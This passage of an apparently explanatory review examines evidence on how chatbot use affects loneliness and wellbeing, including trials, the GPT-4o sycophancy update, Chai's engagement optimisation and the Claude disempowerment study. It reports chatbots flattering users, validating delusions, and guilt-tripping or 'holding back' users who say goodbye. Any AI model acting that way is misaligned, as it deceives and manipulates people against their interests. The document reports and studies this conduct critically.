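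Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether a minority of participants had been badly affected. Between the first session and the follow-up, about 6 to 8% became noticeably more depressed or anxious, or passed the threshold that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were very similar in the advice and hobby groups. Some people will get worse over any few weeks whatever they discuss with a chatbot, which matters when judging individual cases. The researchers used a filter to block potentially harmful replies. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply, so the results may not apply to chatbots that lack this protection.

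None of these trials found that talking to a chatbot about personal problems was better for wellbeing than talking to it about something else. Talking through a problem with a chatbot could still be better than brooding on it alone, but none of the trials tested this.

### Replika and word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either text with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games that involved no AI, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

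The word games are a better comparison than doing nothing, because they also took up time and gave people a daily routine. But with only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. It is decent evidence against a large benefit or harm, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

In the published version of Guingrich and Graziano's study, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social interactions and relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see it this way, but lonelier participants did not. The main measure of impact ignored direction, so a participant who thought Replika had greatly helped a friendship would score the same as one who thought it had ruined one. The result therefore identifies people who may be more strongly affected,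 but not whether the effect is good or bad.

### A chatbot and a fellow student

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared texting a chatbot with texting another person. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, which the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible using findings from relationship science. Others texted another first-year student, chosen at random. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

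UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot was no more effective than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a fellow student. A fall of that size from the starting average in Fang and colleagues' trial would be 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

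The students seem to have been equally engaged with the two partners. The researchers required only one message a day, but students exchanged about eight to ten a day with either partner, according to Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot*. If the partners had been two versions of one product, the company could not have used message counts to tell which version made people less lonely.

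The comparison was unusually favourable to the human texting partners, because nearly all first-semester students are looking for friends and a partner at the same university might become one. Helen can't ask for a stranger who is also new in town and has agreed to text her every day. For someone in her position, the journal is probably the fairer comparison, and the chatbot neither helped more than the journal nor did measurable harm.

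### Trials that found a benefit

The clearest evidence that weeks of chatbot use can improve wellbeing comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. They measured symptoms again after four and eight weeks.

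| Symptoms | Weeks | Change with Therabot | Change on waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 | −6.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | 8 | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Anxiety | 4 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Anxiety | 8 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | 4 | −9.8 | −1.7 |
| Eating disorder risk | 8 | −10.2 | −3.7 |

The three conditions have different scales, so changes can be compared only within each condition. On the PHQ-9, a depression scale from 0 to 27, people given Therabot improved by 3.5 points more after four weeks than those on the waiting list. Heinz and colleagues report effect sizes of about 0.85 to 0.90, which they calculated from odds ratios. Dividing the difference in improvement by the standard deviation of people's changes gives 0.6, which is still a much larger effect than any in the trials of general chatbots.

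Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, more than twice the two hours and 20 minutes that Fang and colleagues' trial required (five minutes a day for 28 days). Therabot users' symptoms improved substantially. This does not show that more time was better for any individual, but it does show that considerable use can accompany better wellbeing.

A second trial found benefits among people who had not been selected for mental illness. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) describes a test of Flourish, a wellbeing app built on generative AI. Over six weeks, 486 undergraduates at three US institutions either had access to the app or were on a waiting list. The students with the app reported more positive emotion, greater resilience and better social wellbeing.

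These results fit the wider literature. In their review of conversational agents as social partners, Li and colleagues found more randomised trials of therapeutic chatbots than of companion chatbots. They consider the evidence for short-term symptom relief relatively strong, but only for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment.

### Why the results differ

One possible reason is the chatbot's purpose. The Therabot team trained their chatbot on conversations that experts wrote to reflect established therapy. In cognitive behavioural therapy, for instance, a therapist may ask a patient to test a belief or try something they have been avoiding. If Helen told such a chatbot that her friend had lost interest, it might suggest phoning the friend to find out, while a companion chatbot might offer only sympathy. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, which could have prevented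 some harm and may have made participants feel looked after.

The participants also differed. Someone with serious depression can improve by six points on the PHQ-9, but someone who starts with a score of 3 can improve by at most three. Most people in the other trials were from the general population, so even an excellent chatbot could have improved their average scores only slightly.

The comparison group may matter just as much. The two trials that found clear benefits both used waiting lists:

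| Trial | Comparison | Result for wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | Large improvement |
| Flourish | Waiting list | Improvement |
| Li and colleagues (students) | Journal | No measurable benefit |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | No measurable benefit or harm |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatting about hobbies | No lasting benefit or harm |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder chatbots | No measurable benefit or harm |
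| Fang and colleagues | Other modes and topics | No measurable benefit or harm |

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. People given the app know they are receiving help and may expect to feel better. People on the list may also put off other ways of dealing with their problems because help is on the way. But comparing one chatbot with another can hide a benefit they share. If any daily conversation with a chatbot improved wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with a waiting list would show that benefit, while a trial comparing warm chatbots with cold ones would show no difference.

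The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots partly supports this explanation. Its three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing, but together they had a small positive effect compared with no chatbot. However, the choice of comparison group is unlikely to explain all of Therabot's advantage. People on the Therabot waiting list improved by 2.6 points on the depression scale in four weeks, and people given Therabot improved by more than twice as much.

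The best way to separate these explanations would be to randomly assign people with similar symptoms to a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot or an equally absorbing activity without AI. If people using the therapy chatbot improved more than those using the general one, the therapy chatbot's design would be the likely reason. If both chatbot groups improved equally, and more than the third group, the benefit would come from something the chatbots share, such as the chance to put a problem into words.

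### What four weeks cannot show

Some possible harms would take much longer than a month to appear, since a friendship can survive four weeks of neglect. Benefits could take as long, for example if a person slowly gained the confidence to meet people. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may make them lonelier over time. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so it is better evidence of the order of these changes than of their cause.

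The trials also involved much less use than the cases that cause most concern. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent at most about three and a half hours with the chatbot over four weeks, which some Replika users would reach in two days. If harm begins only above an hour of use a day, these trials probably would not have detected it.

Rare harms are also easy to miss. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm during conversations, and people pressed it only for technical problems. Although none of the 1,996 participants reported harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670 (the usual upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,500 people among a million similar users. The button would also miss anyone who did not realise that the conversations were harming them.

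Few of the trials checked whether people kept using the chatbot once the payments and reminders stopped. Guingrich and Graziano did so four weeks after their trial ended, but Kirk and colleagues only asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

Outside experiments, people also choose whether to confide in a chatbot, which may change how they experience the conversation. In two further experiments by Shi and colleagues, 944 people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with AI or with a stranger, then were randomly assigned to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People who had wanted AI and got it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a stranger, but those who got AI after preferring a person generally did not. The AI's replies were equally empathetic to both groups, according to the researchers' automated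 ratings.

After a five-minute conversation, 70% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to AI made people more likely to choose it, whether or not they had wanted it at first. Trials that assign chatbots to everyone may therefore underestimate how quickly preferences change in people who never meant to confide in a chatbot. They may also underestimate how much willing users enjoy chatbots.

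## What company product tests and user ratings reward

Company product tests let people use a chatbot as they like, which the randomised trials mostly did not. The product tests often involve thousands of people and record how long they stay, whether they return and which replies they approve of. These data can show which chatbot a company will choose if it follows its usual measures, but not how that chatbot affects users' wellbeing.

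### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how one update went wrong, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not always track use closely. When it hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, some staff asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT, according to Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

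OpenAI published its own account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. The two accounts agree on the main events:

1. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.
2. OpenAI compared these versions in an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.
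3. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.
4. OpenAI released HH anyway. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
5. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.
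6. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG, which took about a day.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning about sycophancy was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag it, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the release, and it trusted the good A/B results over its testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

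An A/B test is good evidence that a new version changes behaviour, so HH probably made people return more often. But neither account gives the size of the increase. HH also combined several changes, including better memory and more recent information, so some people may have come back because it was more useful.

Two things may explain why test users liked HH but the public mocked it. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Also, people in an A/B test see only one version, whereas after the release users could compare HH with the previous week's ChatGPT and with examples that others posted online. People who tried three chatbots in turn in the experiment seemed better at recognising flattery than people who had talked to only one.

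After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG remained the default, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people who used ChatGPT for hours a day that spring and summer came to serious harm.

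### Why user feedback made the model more sycophantic

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For HH, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

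An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 5 points above a flattering one, and the ratings signal scores the flattering reply 10 points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores 2 points higher overall (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10). If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores 1 point higher, so training now pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

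Dropping the ratings would also lose useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might correct for flattery that people tire of, but it would not for flattery they keep enjoying while it harms them.

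The episode is strong evidence that users' approval makes the next version more validating. It is weaker evidence that this training loop continues by itself, because OpenAI interrupted it after a few days.

### What happened to the model and the metric

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Platformer reported a large backlash against the decision to cut off access to GPT-4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*.

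In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had raised daily returns, so a team judged only by this target would have had a reason to keep it. The target doesn't require a flattering chatbot, since faster replies might achieve the same increase.

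In December, Altman followed with a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, which Newsday says covered speed, reliability and personalisation. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Magzter reports that he also asked for "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. OpenAI had partly blamed such data for the April failure, although "better use" could include correcting for its bias. An extract from the Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* says that much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so people probably preferred them more for their manner than their ability.

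OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, that would be about 800,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how many would have preferred GPT-4o, because most people use whichever model a product gives them. The company also said that feedback from users who missed GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also added controls that let people choose how warm ChatGPT should be.

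Developers can still use GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports on people who tried to recreate it. Sources describes a user who moved her companion to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, cancelling a $20 subscription and paying $130 for Anthropic's most expensive plan. OpenAI's retention figures would count her as a lost user, but she was still using a chatbot and paying more for it.

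OpenAI still treats frequent use as a sign of progress. It missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes adoption as "deepening" because people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. By December 2026 the company was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that the method can count one person more than once. These weekly totals don't show whether OpenAI met its 5% goal for daily users.

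### Selecting replies for engagement at Chai

OpenAI says it did not intend to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but Chai Research openly set out to maximise engagement. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company did this with an early language model. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. A second, smaller model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

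The scoring model had learned from the app's own records, with no human raters. One version predicted whether the user would carry on talking after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with users whose chatbot had no scoring model:

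| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise the share to about 13%.

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention. The version that predicted whether users would accept a reply hardly lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was twice as large. People seem to have come back mainly because the chatbot gave them fewer replies they disliked. This fits the theory that returning to a chatbot reflects a more considered judgment than staying in a conversation does, and it gives some support to companies that prefer return rate to time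 spent.

Star ratings were much less informative. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A scoring model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could have been due to chance. Models trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened them by 9 to 10%. Ratings like these can help a company find bad replies, but they are little help in telling a good reply from one that only pleases the user.

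Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement. They assumed people who talk longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and they did not ask whether users were less lonely or slept less. The paper is a rough draft, with some results still marked "X%". It is best read as a historical record of how easily a company could raise retention by almost a third with a small model and data it already had.

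### Manipulative replies to goodbyes

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often users say goodbye. In three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% included a goodbye. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations, so an app that responds manipulatively to goodbyes will mostly affect its most engaged users.

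The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

| App | Manipulative replies to goodbyes |
|---|---|
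| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 13% of these replies, the chatbot acted as if the user could not leave without its permission, sometimes by describing itself physically holding the user back.

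De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some apps exploit goodbyes, but the test doesn't show why the chatbots wrote these replies. On several apps the researchers talked to popular characters that users could choose, and a possessive character may cling to the user because its role calls for it. A model might also have learned such replies from fiction. The result for Flourish, the wellbeing app that improved students' mood in a six-week trial, shows that a companion can let users leave. Of the other five apps, Chai had the lowest rate of these replies even though it has a history of training for retention, so optimising for engagement doesn't always lead to this tactic.

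To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on those in the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

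| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

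All five tactics significantly increased how many messages and words people wrote and how long they stayed. The "one more thing" hook drew about 16 times as many messages as a neutral farewell, but the ratio was that high mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral one. The hook added about three messages and 82 seconds. Part of that increase came from the hook's design, since people had to reply to find out what the one more thing was.

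The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after the reply and analysed which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for every tactic, but not the increase in time, probably because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

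The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the emotions, which weakens the analysis of feelings. A further experiment with 1,160 people strengthens the finding about enjoyment. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after the hook and 51 after a neutral farewell, but expected enjoyment of continuing was about 57 in both groups. The hook worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

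These experiments come close to isolating what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, since a single reply kept people in a conversation they had decided to end but didn't make it more enjoyable. They don't show that anyone's wellbeing fell. Losing 82 seconds once is trivial. If the hook worked every night for a year, the lost time would add up to more than eight hours, but people would probably learn to ignore it.

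The cruder tactics would probably lower the return rate. People who imagined a chatbot begging them to stay or grabbing their arm had a much stronger wish to stop using the app. The hook, the most effective tactic, did not increase that wish. A company that tested all five tactics and kept whichever lengthened conversations without driving people away would choose the hook.

### Risky conversations with Claude

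In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of harm. They examined whether a conversation could distort what a user believes, replace the user's values with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values, which they call "disempowerment potential". They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. Some of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

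One Claude model filtered out conversations unlikely to involve any of the three risks, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from none to severe on each risk. Suppose Helen asked whether her friend had lost interest in her. If Claude admitted it couldn't know, that would count as no risk to her beliefs. If it agreed without question that her friend had, that might count as moderate. The risk would be severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, such as that her friend was part of a plot against her.

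| Risk to the user's | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments as a matter of course | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

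Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk to users' beliefs. Risk was also more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude more often validated what they already thought than invented facts, which it rarely did. The validation was most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Users usually asked for it and then built on it, which is consistent with the conversation loop. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, because users also hand over their judgment willingly.

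The figures for severe cases are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. The model rated risks to beliefs as moderate about five times as often as severe. If it had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total.

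### How users rated the risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones don't fully explain it.

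When a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. The share of thumbs-up fell well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Where users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average. Most of them still held the belief, so from their point of view Claude had helped them see the truth.

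The study compared different conversations and did not follow anyone over time, so it does not show that users liked a reply at first and changed their minds later. The contrast is partly a result of how the researchers found the cases. They identified many cases of harm to actions by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they regret taking Claude's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They also identified some false beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are already a form of praise.

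A company that trains its chatbot on thumbs-down ratings may learn that someone regrets sending an angry message, but only if that person returns to the same conversation and rates it. The company will get the wrong signal from someone who is grateful for a delusion. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

The proportion of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during the year. A training loop could explain the rise, but so could other changes. For instance, as models improve, people have fewer basic errors to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

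### How a preference model scored risky replies

Companies don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 test conversations to elicit risky replies, for example by having the user ask for advice on a personal decision. Claude produced 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to choose the best from a growing number of candidates, much as Chai's scoring model had chosen from four.

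Giving Anthropic's preference model more candidate replies to choose from made little difference to the share of risky replies it selected. If half of the candidates were risky, a model whose rankings were unrelated to risk would select a risky reply half of the time, regardless of the number of candidates. A model that always ranked risky replies last would select one only when every candidate was risky, which would happen about 6% of the time with four candidates. Anthropic's model was much closer to the first case.

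This is better than the ratings alone would suggest, because a model that had simply learned users' approval might have favoured the risky replies. But it also means training with this preference model would do little to remove them. The result is only a rough guide to what happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose unusually tempting conversations and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes treated the same advice differently depending on whether it came with a phrase like "but you know best".

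### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness and argues that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will keep their subscriptions. It also says it has changed how it uses feedback since the GPT-4o update and is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

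This argument has some merit. Chai's retention rose most when its chatbot avoided replies that people rejected, and a chatbot that never helped anyone would struggle to keep over a billion users. But OpenAI's experience shows that return visits are not enough to judge a chatbot by. Users came back more often to HH, and within days the company decided that HH was worse than the version it had replaced. OpenAI learned this from its testers' impressions and from public complaints, not from the return rate. People can complain more easily about absurd flattery than about a subtle bias in advice on a friendship.

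The argument that users will leave a chatbot that harms them also depends on users noticing the harm. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs apparently did not notice it, and the "one more thing" hook did not make users more inclined to quit.

These data can't show whether the more engaging versions left people better or worse off. OpenAI did not report the loneliness or mood of people who received HH, and Chai recorded only what people did in the app. De Freitas and colleagues followed people for at most ten minutes after a goodbye. Sharma and colleagues used single conversations to measure risks to people's judgment, which is different from wellbeing. Someone could let Claude write all their difficult messages and be happier for it. The evidence shows that product tests can reward replies that look harmful, or that keep people talking without increasing their enjoyment. It doesn't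 establish either form of divergence between engagement and wellbeing, because wellbeing might have fallen, stayed flat or risen.

Chai's retention tests, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, were large enough to study loneliness too. If all of those users had filled in a loneliness questionnaire on day 30, the company could probably have detected an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the size of the improvement people gained from deactivating Facebook in 2018. But most people ignore such questionnaires, and if only one in ten replied, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 standard deviations or more. The result could also be misleading if the people who had stopped using the app, whether because it made them miserable or because they no longer needed it, were the least likely to answer.

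## Surveys and usage records of heavy users

Surveys can measure how people's lives are going, which product tests rarely do, and unlike most trials, they can include people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours a day. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and found that 5.5% regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI tools. The true share may be lower, because the participants came from a commercial online panel and 35% of them used AI for mental health support every week, while Pew's surveys suggest that such use is much less common.

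### Emotional conversations among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined OpenAI's usage records with a survey. They studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional conversations. They defined heavy users as people who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

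To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a language model look for signs of emotional use, and no person read the conversations:

1. The model answered five broad questions about each conversation, such as whether it suggested loneliness or dependence on the chatbot.
2. If an answer was yes, the model looked for more specific signs from a list of 20. For example, the user might seek comfort, or the chatbot might call the user "honey".
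3. The researchers calculated the share of each user's conversations that contained each sign.

The model made about 36 million such judgments on more than three million conversations. Heavy users showed every sign more often than the comparison group, and some signs more than twice as often. But the signs were very unevenly distributed. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. A sign appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed it in more than half of theirs. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for seeking comfort may not be the same people as the top tenth for pet names.

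Even extremely heavy use doesn't reliably show that someone is having emotional conversations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours a day may be practising Spanish, for example. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes emotional engagement as rare across the platform, and points out that harm to the few users who engage emotionally might not show up in overall averages.

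People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to have it aloud, and voice itself may not make conversations more emotional. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But the trial by MIT and OpenAI, which assigned voice or text at random, found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations.

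### What the ChatGPT survey could and could not measure

In November 2024, 4,076 people answered a short survey on ChatGPT's website, including 1,743 of the heavy users. Heavy users and the other respondents gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend or preferred it to talking face to face.

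Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotional use in their conversations, including seeking support and expressing affection. This suggests that the automatic method for finding these signs detects real emotional use, but it doesn't show whether these friendships are good for people.

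The survey did not include a loneliness questionnaire. The language model could detect people talking about loneliness, but many lonely people never mention it, and those who do may feel better afterward. The survey question closest to measuring dependence was whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT, and someone might say yes because they need it for work. The study's evidence that heavier users are lonelier and more dependent comes from the accompanying trial, in which participants chose how long to talk.

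The survey may also have missed some of the most relevant people, because it was optional and appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

The researchers also followed heavy users for up to three months. For most of those with at least 14 days of use, signs of emotional use stayed level or became less common, but for a small group they increased. This is evidence against the idea that heavy users typically become increasingly emotionally involved. However, people joined the study only once they were already using voice mode very heavily, so some may have become more involved before then.

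### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, romantic partners, mentors or fictional characters. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used it for more than a month. Participants rated six statements from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from other people. Of these participants, 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions containing almost 465,000 messages. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

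The researchers' estimates of how common companionship was depended on the measure they used. Only 11.8% of participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the chatbot they talked to most. Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one companionship conversation. Some of this was probably fiction, since 68% of the donated sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play, and people can role-play a romance without regarding the character as a companion.

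Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing on all three measures. On a scale from 1 to 7, people whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship scored 0.48 points lower than other equally intensive users. This is roughly a third of a standard deviation, or about four times the improvement from deactivating Facebook in 2018. The gap was 0.32 points when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead.

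More intensive use of any kind, by contrast, was associated with higher wellbeing. This result contradicts a simple link between heavy use and harm, but only one of the seven questions used to measure intensity asked about minutes or hours per day. Others asked whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbots, or would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. A cheerful person who enjoys the app might score highly without spending long on it. The positive association did not appear among the people who donated their chats.

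### Intensity, self-disclosure and human support

Zhang and colleagues found that the wellbeing gap between companionship users and other users was larger among people who used chatbots more intensively or were more willing to confide in them. The coefficients in their models imply these differences, in points on the seven-point scale:

| Participant's level of intensity or self-disclosure | Gap by intensity | Gap by self-disclosure |
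|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| Average | −0.40 | −0.28 |
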